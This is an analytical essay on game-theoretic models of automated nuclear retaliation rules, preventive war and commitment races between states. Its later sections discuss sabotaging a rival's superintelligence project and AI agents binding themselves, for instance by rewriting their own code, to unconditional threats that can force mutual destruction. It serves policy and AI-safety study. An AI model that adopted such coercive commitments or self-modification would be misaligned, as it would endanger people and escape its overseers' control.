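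In their example, a single attacker has an opportunity to attack half the time, and its gain from doing so is equally likely to be 0.25 or 1. A weak signal appears a third of the time whether or not an attack has happened. A strong signal appears half the time after an attack and a sixth of the time otherwise.

| | Without commitment | With commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation after the weak signal | 1/2 | 0 |
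| Retaliation after the strong signal | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Expected cost that attacking adds | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Who attacks, given the opportunity | Both kinds of attacker | Only the kind that gains 1 |

Retaliating after the weak signal deters nobody, because attacking doesn't make that signal any more likely. Attacking adds 1/3 to the probability of the strong signal, so it raises the attacker's expected loss by 1/3 of the probability that the defender retaliates after that signal. Raising the probability of retaliation to 3/4 makes the added loss 1/4, just enough to stop an attacker who would gain 1/4. The overall probability of an attack falls from 1/2 to 1/4. (The paper gives the fall as from 1 to 1/4, but its first figure covers only the times when the attacker has an opportunity.) Once attacks are rarer, three out of four weak signals are false alarms, and the defender does better to ignore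 them.

In a separate policy article, *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) advise the United States to retaliate aggressively when an attack's origin is clear and to hold back when it isn't. A could build the same policy into its machine by requiring strong evidence of who attacked. The standard of proof would then work much like *k*, since B could do anything that left too little evidence to meet it.

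Their proof only partly covers A's situation. They assume that the defender benefits from retaliating against the right attacker, so its threat is credible whenever it knows who attacked. In the deterrence game, A would lose by retaliating even if it were certain that B was responsible.

### Lower, broader and vaguer triggers

A can reply by lowering *k*, and at *k* = 0.1 A would keep about 0.9 of the object. A machine's threat stays just as credible however small the offence, whereas few people would believe a leader who threatened to start a nuclear war over one beach. But lowering *k* from 0.3 to 0.1 gains A only 0.2 points, and a rise of about 1.8 percentage points in the chance of an accidental war would cancel that gain.

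States that try to stop others from acquiring nuclear weapons also have to choose where to draw a red line. Altman and Miller compare red lines such as enriching uranium, building a weapon and conducting a nuclear test, and ask how a state could exploit each one. A red line at testing, for example, would let the other state do everything short of a test.

If the trigger is low, B's government must also control everyone who might set it off. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the small seizures of territory since 1945 often stemmed from military officers' career incentives, and that the aim was frequently to be seen seizing something. An officer who wants a promotion might cross a line that B's leaders have good reason to respect.

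Another way to protect small shares is a tripwire, a small force stationed where an intruder can hardly avoid attacking it. In slides for the research firm NSI (2018), Altman calls tripwires "often the best policy tool" against faits accomplis and gives West Berlin as a precedent. He adds that clear declarations do not solve every problem and that deploying a tripwire can provoke the other side. If A tied its rule to attacks on such a force, B could not take a guarded part of the island without meeting the trigger, but parts without troops would stay exposed.

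A could also broaden the trigger to cover more kinds of act, such as blockades or landings by unmarked soldiers. This may forbid things that B already does and values. If B loses *d* by giving them up, yielding is worth −*d* instead of 0, and B yields only when it puts the chance of retaliation above (*V* + *d*)/(*V* + *L*), so the broader rule has to be more believable to have the same effect. With *V* at 1, *L* at 10 and *d* at 1, the threshold doubles from about 9 percent to 18 percent.

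Under the broadest trigger, A would retaliate against B for any attack, whoever carried it out. B could no longer escape retaliation by hiding its role, but other states could start a war between A and B by attacking A. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga points out that anyone who wanted a war between the United States and China would have every reason to carry out a hack that looked Chinese.

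A's remaining reply is to leave B unsure where the trigger lies. Schelling gives the example of Quemoy and Matsu, two islands held by Taiwan close to the Chinese coast. The Eisenhower administration said that an attack on them might or might not bring an American response, depending on whether it looked like part of an assault on Taiwan itself. Leaders can put off that judgement until the attack comes, but an automated system has to be programmed beforehand, so A would have to keep the instructions secret or build in some randomness.

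Secrecy can work very well in the model. Suppose B thinks *k* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Taking a share *x* then carries a chance *x* of retaliation and gives B, on average,

*x* × (1 − *x*) − 10*x*.

This is below 0 for any share, so B takes nothing and A keeps the whole object. It would still be below 0 if retaliation reduced B's payoff by only 1, the value of the object.

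B would probably not consider every trigger equally likely, though, because it would ask what A was willing to risk a war over. If B were sure that A would never have set *k* below 0.2, it could safely take almost that much. But B could guess wrong. A secret trigger that frightens B off completely gives A 1 point, compared with 0.7 for announcing a trigger of 0.3, but A loses this advantage if the chance that B misjudges the trigger and crosses it is more than about 2.7 percent. Such misjudgements are a danger even when people make the decisions. According to the Dickey Center's summary, Altman's book traces many wars since 1945 to faits accomplis that went wrong.

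Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2025) see some indication that international crises are most volatile in their early stages, because the two sides often do not yet understand each other's red lines. Leaders can clarify those lines through protests and warnings as a crisis goes on. If A relied on a secret trigger, its officials could not warn B without revealing part of the secret. If they gave no warning, B would find out where the trigger was when the machine fired.

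## When the rival strikes before the rule takes effect

Before activation, B could also attack. It could go to war with A or destroy only the system that A is building.

In the deterrence game as it stands, B would never go to war to stop the rule from taking effect, because war leaves B with −10, while waiting for the rule and then yielding leaves it with 0. An early war makes sense only if it would hurt B much less than the retaliation the rule threatens, or if B would lose far more than one object by waiting. B could lose that much if the rule also strengthened A's position in every later dispute.

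### The promise that A cannot make

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually a settlement both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argues that one reason states sometimes fail to reach it is that a state that expects to become stronger cannot credibly promise to go easy on its rival later. Nobody can enforce the promise, and both states know that the stronger one will want to break it. The rival may therefore attack while its position is still good. Fearon stresses that it may do so because it fears "the peace it will have to accept", even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later.

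Fearon illustrates this with Germany in 1914, when Russia's growing military power alarmed German leaders. A stronger Russia might never have attacked, but it could have pushed harder in the Balkans, where Germany's ally Austria-Hungary had the most to lose. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that there was no point in making it. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

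A has the same difficulty as Russia. Before the rule takes effect, A can promise B a lasting share of whatever they dispute. But the machine only commits A to retaliate and doesn't stop it from asking for more, so once the rule is active, A can take that share back and B will not dare to respond.

### When war pays

To see when B would fight, suppose that the two states dispute the catch from the waters around the island and divide it again every year. A full year's catch is worth 1. Four quantities matter, and the letters have new meanings in this section:

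- *p* is the share of the catch that B expects from a war. If the winner takes all of it for good, *p* is B's chance of winning.
- *c* is what the war costs B, as a share of each year's catch.
- *d* is the weight B gives to next year compared with this year.
- *m* is the share B gets each year after activation.

War gives B *p* − *c* every year, which adds up to (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *d*). If B holds back, A can give it at most the whole catch this year, and *m* in every year after that. Together these are worth 1 + *d* × *m*/(1 − *d*). B fights if war is worth more. Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives the condition for an early war:

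*p* − *c* > (1 − *d*) + *d* × *m*.

Suppose *p* is 0.6, *c* is 0.1, *d* is 0.9, and B gets nothing after activation. Getting the whole catch for ever would be worth 10 to B. War is worth 5 and waiting is worth at most 1, so B fights even if A hands over everything it can this year. B would prefer to wait only if *m* were at least about 0.44.

The inequality is a special case of one in Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Powell compares the coming shift in power with what the two states save by staying at peace. If war would cost A 0.1 a year as well, A could expect 0.3 a year from fighting, or 3 in total. War would give the two states 8 between them out of a possible 10, so peace saves 2. If A waits for activation, it secures the whole catch from next year on, which is worth 9 today, or 6 more than it could get by fighting now. The saving of 2 is too small to offset this gain of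 6. Powell shows that the same comparison explains several kinds of war that Fearon had treated separately.

A more patient B is more likely to attack. If *d* were 0.3, waiting would be worth up to 0.7 on the scale of the inequality and war only 0.5, so B would wait, taking this year's catch and accepting the loss of the rest. If *m* is 0 and *p* and *c* keep these values, B attacks whenever *d* is above 0.5.

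Fearon treats the harm from war as a one-time loss. A loss of 1 is equivalent to losing 0.1 a year when *d* is 0.9, but only 0.01 a year when *d* is 0.99, so it would hardly matter to a very patient state. Powell instead assumes that war destroys a fixed fraction of every later year's benefits, so patience does not make the loss negligible. His version suits a war that might involve nuclear weapons, because much of the damage would last.

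### Buying the rival off

A can avoid an early war by leaving B enough of the catch after activation to make waiting better than war, for example by setting a looser trigger. If the rule fires only when B takes a share *k* of the catch, B can take just under *k* every year, so *m* is about equal to *k*. In the illustration, a trigger at 0.3 would be too tight, because waiting would be worth 0.37 to B and war 0.5, but a trigger at 0.45 would be loose enough.

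A might therefore have to give up nearly half of what the automation was meant to protect. B would also have to believe that A would not replace the machine with a stricter one a year later. A could make this more believable by giving B something during the window that A couldn't easily take back, such as a naval base in the disputed waters. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by handing over some of the sources of its new strength, because this may avert an attack. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. States that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too.

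A could also introduce the rule slowly. In Powell's models, large and rapid shifts of power lead to war, and activating the rule all at once is a sudden shift. Suppose the rule covers a tenth of the waters after one year, another tenth after two, and so on for ten years. A war over the remaining waters would be worth 0.5 a year to B at the start, 0.45 a year later and 0.4 the year after that. A could then keep the peace by giving B 95 percent of the catch in the first year, 90 percent in the second and 85 percent in the third, or the same value in money. Each year B would be no worse off waiting than fighting. A would end up with everything, but it would have to give up a lot along the way, and B would have ten years to look for another response.

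### Commitment without new weapons

Most research on preventive war concerns states that are gaining soldiers, weapons or wealth. An automated retaliation rule need not give A any of these, and this greatly weakens the case for an early war.

If activation left the war unchanged, B could still fight next year and get 0.5 a year. It would never settle for less, so *m* would be at least 0.5. Waiting would be worth at least 0.1 + 0.45, or 0.55, which is more than war. The result does not depend on these numbers, because B has no reason to rush into a war that it could fight equally well later.

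B benefits from an early war only if activation would make war worse for B. It may well do so, because the machine might use weapons over fishing rights that A's leaders never would. But to strike early, B would also have to believe that A's leaders would hold those weapons back even if B attacked A itself. Schelling's remark that nobody doubts a state's readiness to defend its homeland applies to A even before activation. If an early war brought on even part of the retaliation that B wanted to escape, *c* would rise. In the illustration, war stops being worthwhile once *c* reaches 0.5, and a nuclear exchange would surely push *c* above that. It is therefore dangerous to strike early against a state that is already able and willing to retaliate for an attack on itself.

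The models of shifting power fit much better if A's ability to retaliate is weak to begin with. If only a few leaders in one city can order a launch, B may think it could kill them first. Automation would remove that chance, so it would change the military balance as well as A's resolve, and B would have a real advantage to lose at activation.

### Striking only the system

B could avoid a general war by attacking only the machine, with a bomb, an agent or malicious code. The original deterrence game is enough to show when B gains from this. If the strike succeeds, B can take the object, A concedes and B gets 1. If the strike fails and A does not retaliate, A completes the rule, and B yields and gets 0. If A retaliates, B gets −10, as before.

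If a failed strike always draws retaliation, and *s* is the chance of success, B gets *s* − 10 × (1 − *s*) on average. Striking then beats yielding only if *s* is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. If a failed strike draws retaliation only one time in ten, B loses an average of 1 when a strike fails, so striking beats yielding whenever *s* is above one half.

Both calculations assume that A lets a successful strike pass. The table drops that assumption in its last two rows.

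| Chance of retaliation after a failed strike | Chance of retaliation after a successful strike | Chance of success that B needs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0 | More than 91 percent |
| 10 percent | 0 | More than 50 percent |
| 1 percent | 0 | More than 9 percent |
| 10 percent | 5 percent | More than 69 percent |
| 10 percent | 10 percent | No chance is high enough |

In the last row, even a strike that is sure to succeed leaves B worse off than yielding, because a 10 percent chance of retaliation is above B's threshold of 1/11.

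A's leaders could still choose whether to retaliate after such a strike, and retaliating would leave them 10 worse off. They might accept the loss of a computer without responding, especially if nobody had died and they couldn't prove who was responsible. This favours covert sabotage over bombing, because a failed cyberattack may look like an ordinary fault, while a failed air raid leaves wreckage.

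The effect of a successful strike may also be temporary. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the usual account of preventive war does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem that caused it. The objection is stronger for a strike on a machine, because A's engineers can build another. In the fishing example, a strike that delays the rule by two years is worth at most two years' catch to B, or 1.9 out of 10. B might have to strike again each time A rebuilt, and A would learn from each attack where the system was vulnerable.

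### A trigger that covers the command system

A can write the trigger to include attacks on the system's own sensors, computers and communication links. North Korea has announced a rule of roughly this kind. Once such a rule is active, a strike on the system succeeds only if it disables every part before any part can respond. Otherwise, retaliation is certain, as in the first row of the table.

This protection begins only when the rule is activated. It makes striking after activation much more dangerous for B than striking before, so it gives B a stronger reason to strike early. A could respond by first activating a small rule that covered only attacks on the project, then adding the dispute over the object. This would shorten the time B had to strike but not eliminate it, because B could still strike before the small rule was ready.

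Until the rule takes effect, A has to rely on its leaders' word that they would retaliate for an attack on the project. B has more reason to believe this threat than one made over the island, because the attack would fall on A's own territory and forces. The threat is less convincing against a cyberattack of uncertain origin.

This kind of trigger must also distinguish an attack by B from a power cut, a software error or an intrusion by a third party, any of which might look like the start of B's strike. Suppose that without the extra trigger B would have an even chance of disabling the active system and taking the object. The trigger is then worth half a point to A. If a false alarm started a war, A would lose 11 points, the difference between keeping the object and fighting over it, so about a 4.5 percent chance of such a false alarm would cancel the benefit.

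### The length of the window

A long window before activation gives B time to find the system, plan an attack and try again if the first attempt fails. It also gives both sides time to bargain and A time to cancel. If B learns of the project only days before activation, it can do little, but it also has no time to check whether the report is true.

The danger is greatest if A finishes the system but leaves it switched off until a crisis, which former Soviet officers say was the plan for Perimeter. B would then see A preparing to switch it on when both sides already expected war, and B might have only hours to decide whether to strike first.

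A may also want to attack first if it sees B preparing to attack. Powell treats a first-strike advantage as another kind of power shift, because a state that keeps talking gives its opponent the chance to attack. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the disputed catch, and each state's chance of winning rises if it attacks first and falls by the same amount if the other does. If that amount is more than 12.5 percentage points, no division of the catch would keep both states from attacking. Fearon thinks leaders rarely face so stark a choice. The European powers had been at peace with the same military technology until the summer of 1914, and during the crisis they had political reasons to wait as well as military reasons to attack first. He expects first-strike advantages to make other disputes harder to settle more often than they cause wars by themselves.

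B can also use the window for measures short of an attack, such as sanctions, new alliances or a larger force near the island. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does not know whether its rival's aims conflict with its own. Limited containment reduces what a hostile rival gains by pretending to be friendly, so friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of friendly intentions. In the model, this evidence is good enough to prevent war even before a large shift in power, and preventive war occurs only when the declining state knows the two sides' goals are incompatible.

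That exception describes the deterrence game, in which only one state can have the island. The model is more useful if B is unsure why A is automating. A might have no plans for the island and want only to be certain that it could retaliate after losing its leaders to a first strike. B would then gain something by waiting to see how A behaves.

### Building in secret

The obvious way for A to avoid an early strike is to hide the project until the rule is active and then announce it. An automated rule should be easier to hide than a missile force, since it may consist largely of software connected to weapons A already has. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's argument to advanced AI, points out that satellites can show how large a data centre is but not which algorithms it runs.

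Secrecy can expose a state to attack even when it has nothing to hide. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, observe that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that states choose to make. In their model, war does not occur if the rival can see these investments perfectly, because the threat of a preventive attack stops the state from investing. If the rival may miss them, a state may be tempted to build in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Because the rival knows this, it may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is building anything.

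The fishing example can show both outcomes. Suppose B now gets 0.6 of the catch each year and A gets 0.4. Both prefer this to war, which would give B 0.5 and A 0.3. If B could see everything, A would not start the project, because B would attack and leave A with less than it has now.

If A can hide the project, completing it would raise A's total from 4 to 9.4. Let *g* be the probability B assigns to A building a rule that will take effect next year. Waiting gives B 0.6 if A is building and 6 if it is not, or 6 − 5.4*g* on average. War gives B 5, so B attacks once *g* is above about 19 percent. B might therefore go to war even when it thinks A is probably not building the rule. If B expected to do slightly better in the war, with *p* at 0.65, it would attack once *g* was above about 9 percent.

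If A had no such project, it would want to prove it. It could open its command centres to inspectors, but they would learn much about how to attack those centres, and A could easily move a program before they arrived. The essay on advanced AI favours more openness about what states have built, but concedes that a country might become more worried as it learned more about its adversary's progress. Debs and Monteiro's result gives a reason for this. In their model, openness keeps the peace by deterring the investment. If A had already invested, B would only learn from it when to strike.

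A would also have to announce the finished system suddenly. B would have seen no tests or construction, so it might take the announcement for a bluff. B would find it much easier to believe in a project it had followed for years, but it could have attacked that project at any time.

### Tests of the power-shift argument

No study has observed how states respond when a rival is about to automate retaliation, so the available evidence comes from partly similar situations.

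Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), tested Fearon's model in a laboratory with 72 students. He paired them anonymously, and one student in each pair, as A, offered the other, as B, a share of a resource. If B refused, both paid a cost of 0.2 and a lottery gave one of them the resource for the rest of the game. A's chance of winning was 30 percent in the first round and 70 percent in every later one, so B's position was about to become much worse. The probability that the game continued after each round was 0.3 for half of the students and 0.7 for the other half.

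This probability corresponds to *d*. At 0.7, the theory predicts that B will refuse any first offer, however generous. At 0.3, B should accept an offer of 0.73. Once they had some experience, students in B's position refused 63 percent of first offers in the longer game and 51 percent in the shorter one. The difference was in the predicted direction but only weakly significant (p = 0.08). It was clearer for offers of at least half the resource, of which they refused 61 and 45 percent.

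The experiment supports the claim that a longer future can make conflict more likely, the opposite of the result in many studies of repeated cooperation. It gives less support to the exact predictions. Players accepted more than a third of first offers in the longer game, although under the theory they should have accepted none. In the shorter game the average offer after practice was 0.63, well below 0.73, which may help explain why players refused so many. The players also risked losing only a few dollars.

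*Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems* (2017) reports two later experiments that also found that people turn down offers when they expect the other side to grow stronger. The researchers measured emotional arousal through changes in how well the skin conducts electricity, because they thought emotion might be part of how people react to losing bargaining power. In all of these experiments, power shifted because the odds of winning changed, and none of them gave one player a machine that would punish the other.

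Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest historical parallel, because one state can also act before another finishes building. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, before either was operating. Israel had already fought wars against both countries.

The two strikes show that a government may attack early when it feels threatened enough. But Iraq and Syria had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while A may already have every weapon its rule would launch. Reactors and enrichment plants are also large, expensive and slow to replace, so a strike on them can delay a nuclear program by years. A strike on a computer program may not delay A's rule that long.

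### The proposal to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that states would sabotage any rival that tried to gain dominance through artificial superintelligence, meaning a system that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. They also recommended making the threat of sabotage a stable basis for restraint. They called this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction.

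In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival. The first is that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. The second is that China will carry out attacks that delay the American effort by at least six months. The third is that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney personally estimates the chances at about 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming that the earlier claims hold. That gives roughly 25 percent for all three, so the prediction is unlikely even though each claim is likely.

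In the early-strike condition, the first claim means that *m* would be close to 0. The second and third concern what the rival would lose by acting. Delaney lists possible attacks ranging from cyberattacks and covert sabotage to missile strikes and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, and expects the milder ones to be much more likely. The main objection is that China might fear escalation, especially if the United States had publicly promised to retaliate for attacks on its AI projects. A could make the same promise about its command system.

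Another objection is that a determined state could protect its computers from sabotage by moving them underground or spreading the work over many sites. Delaney answers that the necessary computing power is now concentrated in few places and that protecting it would take time, during which the rival might catch up. A could protect its computers more easily, because an if-then rule for launching weapons needs far less computing power than training an advanced AI system.

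Critics also say that AI progress has no clear point at which a rival should act. The leader could expand its projects a little at a time, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Delaney replies that an unclear line can still deter, and that a rival could make its limits known by starting with small acts of sabotage. An automated retaliation rule does reach a definite point of no return when it is activated, but B may not be able to tell in advance when that will happen. Warning A through small acts of sabotage would be risky, since A might respond by activating the rule sooner.

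The essay on advanced AI suggests an answer that goes back to Fearon's problem. It argues that a rival's superintelligence is intolerable because the rival cannot guarantee to use it with restraint. A system that refused to help its own government overpower other countries could supply part of that guarantee. A could build a similar limit into its rule, so that the machine would retaliate only as long as A left B 45 percent of the catch. In the illustration, that share would be just enough to keep B from attacking, if B could inspect the program and A could not secretly replace it.

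## When the rival races to automate too

B could also use the time before A activates its automated retaliation rule to build one of its own. The deterrence game cannot show what B would gain from this, because B has only one move and only A can retaliate. Modeling a race to automate requires a game in which either state can bind itself.

### A game in which either side can stand firm

Suppose both states claim the island and neither holds it. Each decides, without seeing the other's decision, whether to stand firm or stay flexible. The payoffs are again invented.

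| | B stands firm | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| A stands firm | Each gets −10 | A gets 1, B gets 0 |
| A stays flexible | A gets 0, B gets 1 | Each gets 1/2 |

This is the game of chicken with a compromise added. In one equilibrium A stands firm and B gives way, and in another they swap roles, but two similar states have no obvious way to settle which of them gives way. There is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which each state stands firm with the same probability *x*.

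If the other state stands firm with probability *x*, standing firm gives (1 − *x*) × 1 − *x* × 10, or 1 − 11*x*, on average. Staying flexible gives (1 − *x*)/2. A state will leave its choice to chance only if both options are worth the same, so

1 − 11*x* = (1 − *x*)/2.

This gives *x* = 1/21. Each state then expects a payoff of 10/21, or about 0.48, slightly less than the half it would get if compromise were certain. On average, both stand firm and fight in one dispute in 441.

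Now suppose A can bind itself to stand firm before B chooses. B then gets 0 if it gives way and −10 if it stands firm, so it gives way, and A gets 1 instead of 10/21. In the deterrence game only A had a reason to bind itself, but here each state gains by committing first and loses if the other commits first.

### How long the news takes to arrive

A race goes wrong if both states activate their rules before either learns that the other has done so. A simple model shows how likely this is. Each state finishes its system at a random time, at an average rate of *h* per year. If *h* is 1, a state that hasn't finished expects to need another year, however long it has already worked. Each state activates its rule as soon as its system is ready, unless it has learned that the other's rule is active, in which case it stops and gives way. A state takes *t* years to hear of the other's activation and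 believe it.

The two states end up with incompatible commitments, two binding rules that together force a war neither side wants, if the slower state finishes within *t* of the faster one. The chance of this is

1 − exp(−*h* × *t*).

If the two states make incompatible commitments, each gets −10. Otherwise, the first to finish gets 1 and the other gets 0, and each is equally likely to be first. If *w* is the chance of incompatible commitments, racing gives each state (1 − *w*)/2 − 10*w* on average. Yielding without a race gives 0, so racing is better only if *w* is below 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. For *w* to be that low at one expected completion a year, the delay must be under about 18 days.

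| Delay before the news arrives | Chance of incompatible commitments | Average payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0.1 percent | 0.49 |
| 1 day | 0.3 percent | 0.47 |
| 1 week | 1.9 percent | 0.30 |
| 30 days | 7.9 percent | −0.33 |
| 90 days | 21.9 percent | −1.79 |

With these illustrative figures, the two states can gain little from the race. If neither could automate, each would expect 10/21. Racing gives them more than that only if the news arrives within about 20 hours. If it arrives between 20 hours and 18 days, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither could race.

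When the delay is longer than 18 days, a state should race only if it expects the other not to. The decision to race is then itself a game of chicken. With a delay of 30 days, each state races about 61 percent of the time in the symmetric equilibrium, and the chance of war is about 3 percent, compared with 0.2 percent if neither could automate.

The 18-day limit depends on how fast the states are working. In general, news must arrive in less than about 5 percent of the time a state expects to need. If each state expected to take ten years, news could take nearly six months to arrive and still be fast enough.

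B may also start later or work more slowly than A. If A expects to need one year and B two, B has only a one in three chance of finishing first. But B's limit is still about 18 days, because a slower B is less likely to finish at the wrong moment. If A expected to need six months instead, B's limit would fall to about nine days. B's decision to race therefore depends much more on A's pace than on its own.

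B might try to avoid a clash by finishing its system and then waiting a month for news before activating it. In the model this does not help, because whenever B decides to activate, it still cannot see A's most recent actions, and A is as likely to have activated its rule in those days as in any others.

Each state wants the other to hear of its rule immediately. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) recalls the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will answer any nuclear attack automatically but does not tell the United States, so the machine deters nobody and ends up destroying the world. A prompt announcement may not be enough, since B has reason to suspect a bluff. If B's intelligence agencies needed two months to confirm the claim, the delay would be two months even if A announced its rule within the hour.

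Real projects are less random than the model assumes. If B can watch A's progress, it may know roughly when A will finish and can stop before the two completion dates get too close. If A hides its project to avoid an early strike, B loses this warning and may not stop in time, which endangers both states.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes a similar trap for two countries trying to build AI that could replace people in most economic and military work. Each chooses between a baseline programme and a faster, riskier one without seeing the other's choice. If the advantage of being first is greater than the perceived risk, both tend to speed up. If the risk is greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. In the paper's model, exactly one country succeeds, and the other still benefits from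 the technology. A race to automate retaliation is more dangerous in this respect, because both states can succeed, which is the worst outcome.

Two states in a prisoner's dilemma would both gain from a ban. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that AI should never replace human judgment in launching nuclear weapons, as Shanahan (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. But a pledge does not remove the incentive to build a system in secret. There is little sign that the public would press for a race. In the British survey experiments, an automated threat raised support for military spending no more than an explicit threat under human control did.

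### Automating second

Suppose A finishes automating first, its rule is active, and nobody can revoke it. B then gains nothing on the same issue by automating too. A's leaders have no decision left for B to influence, so B's own rule would only commit it to standing firm, which gives it −10.

This changes if A can still revoke its rule. B could then bind itself to stand firm and tell A, whose leaders would have to choose between switching off their machine and going to war. B would get 1 if A heard the news, believed it and switched off the machine in time, and −10 if not. The payoffs are the same as for a strike on the system that draws retaliation whenever it fails, so B again needs a chance of success above 91 percent, which would depend on A's override working in a crisis.

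B may also have other disputes with A, such as one over a second island that A's rule does not cover. If B commits first there, it gets 1 from the second island while A gets 1 from the first. Each ends up with slightly more than the 20/21 it could expect in total from both disputes if neither state could commit. However, A has already built its machine and may only need to change the instructions to cover the second island, while B has to build a system from scratch. B would have to commit before A made that change.

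A third reason B may automate is to be sure that it can still retaliate after a first strike, rather than to win the dispute. If B's rule fires only when A attacks B's homeland, it is compatible with A's rule, which fires only when B takes the island. Neither rule fires as long as A does not attack and B leaves the island alone.

The two machines could still turn an error into a full exchange. If A's machine launched by mistake, B's machine would launch in return, whereas B's leaders might have waited to find out what had happened. If each machine had a 1 percent chance of a mistaken launch in a year, the chance that at least one of them started a war that year would be about 2 percent.

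### Commitment races

Some AI researchers worry that advanced AI systems could race each other in the same way. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and do not care how their situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat unless it is worried enough about its reputation. If two such agents meet, the one that commits first can control much of what the other does.

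Which commitment counts as "first" depends on what each agent has learned as well as on timing. An agent gives way to a commitment it knows about when it makes its own choice, but it may make a conflicting commitment if it has not yet heard of the other one. The delay *t* represents the same problem in the race between A and B.

Kokotajlo worries mainly that the pressure to be early leads agents to commit before they have thought enough. They would all do better to learn more about the world and each other first, but each risks losing its advantage while it learns. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players can increase a shared prize by continuing, but each is tempted to stop first and take the larger part. If the same holds for states, A and B might fix their triggers before either understands what the other could accept.

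In one of his examples, two AI systems each decide to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One refuses any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into war.

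Both standards would split an island equally if the two states valued it in the same way, but they can differ when the states value its parts differently. Suppose that if A gets *x* from a deal, B can get at most 1 − *x*². The Nash solution gives A about 0.58 and B about 0.67, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 0.62. If A insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B on the Nash solution, A demands 0.62 and B demands 0.67. No deal can meet both demands, even though the two solutions differ by only about 0.05 for either state.

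Better reasoning may not lead all capable agents to the same standard of fairness. A sceptic in the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* sees no convincing argument that most superintelligent systems would share one notion of fairness, because their conclusions may depend on their starting beliefs. Governments also start from different beliefs about who owns an island and what a fair settlement would be.

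Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats, so AI systems may not either. *The Commitment Races problem* answers that an AI could bind itself much more easily than a person, by changing its own code, and might prove to others that it had done so. Kokotajlo adds that brutal threats and costly fights do occur among humans, especially where no authority is above them. States are in this position, and an automated retaliation rule would give them some of an AI's power to bind itself. Even so, he is not certain that commitment races are a big problem.

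### Ways to avoid the clash

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that agents don't have to hurry. An agent that wants to resist threats can think for as long as it likes, provided it binds itself before it reads the other side's commitment. This argument concerns superintelligent systems that learn about each other through simulation and can choose when to look. It helps B less, because B's leaders can hardly avoid hearing about A's rule and may hear about it before B has finished its own.

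The post's author later reported a possible flaw. An agent might benefit from making an exception for opponents that had committed themselves without knowing about it, and giving way to them. If others could benefit from such exceptions, committing rashly might be advantageous after all. The author still defended the narrower claim that agents can keep a small overlap between their demands from becoming a disaster.

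The proposed method is to punish excessive demands in proportion. Suppose two agents each commit to taking 51 percent of a pie before they see the other's demand. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, then destroys another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Each punishment shrinks the other agent's share and so triggers further punishment, until both are left with 47 percent. By the same arithmetic, two demands of 60 percent would leave each side with 20 percent, and two demands of 67 percent would leave them with nothing.

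A state could apply this idea to fishing rights by confiscating part of the catch. The idea would be harder to apply to nuclear weapons, since even the smallest response might destroy far more than was in dispute.

Milder punishment also makes standing firm more attractive. If each state lost 1 in a clash instead of 10, each would stand firm a third of the time in the symmetric equilibrium of the two-sided game, instead of 1 time in 21. Clashes would do less damage but happen far more often, so each state's expected payoff would fall from 10/21 to 1/3.

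The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, tries to deal with this problem in its April 2026 research agenda. In its example, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource. Verification takes time, so both may lock in the demand before seeing that the other has done the same. The result is the same clash as in the race model, except that it is over shares of the resource.

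Conditional commitments are an obvious remedy. B could program its machine to stand down if A had already made an incompatible commitment. The machine could check for one when a crisis came, long after news of A's commitment had arrived, so the delay at activation would no longer matter. If both states' rules gave priority to whichever state had activated first, the second state's machine would stand down and they would avoid war.

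However, each side has a reason to refuse. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that an AI known to drop its demand when it meets an incompatible one invites others to make high demands. The AI may therefore prefer to keep its commitment unconditional. If B's machine always stood down when it met an unconditional rule, A could build such a rule even after B had finished and still take the island. Giving priority to the first rule would prevent this only if both states could verify the activation dates, and each would have an incentive to claim an earlier date for its own rule.

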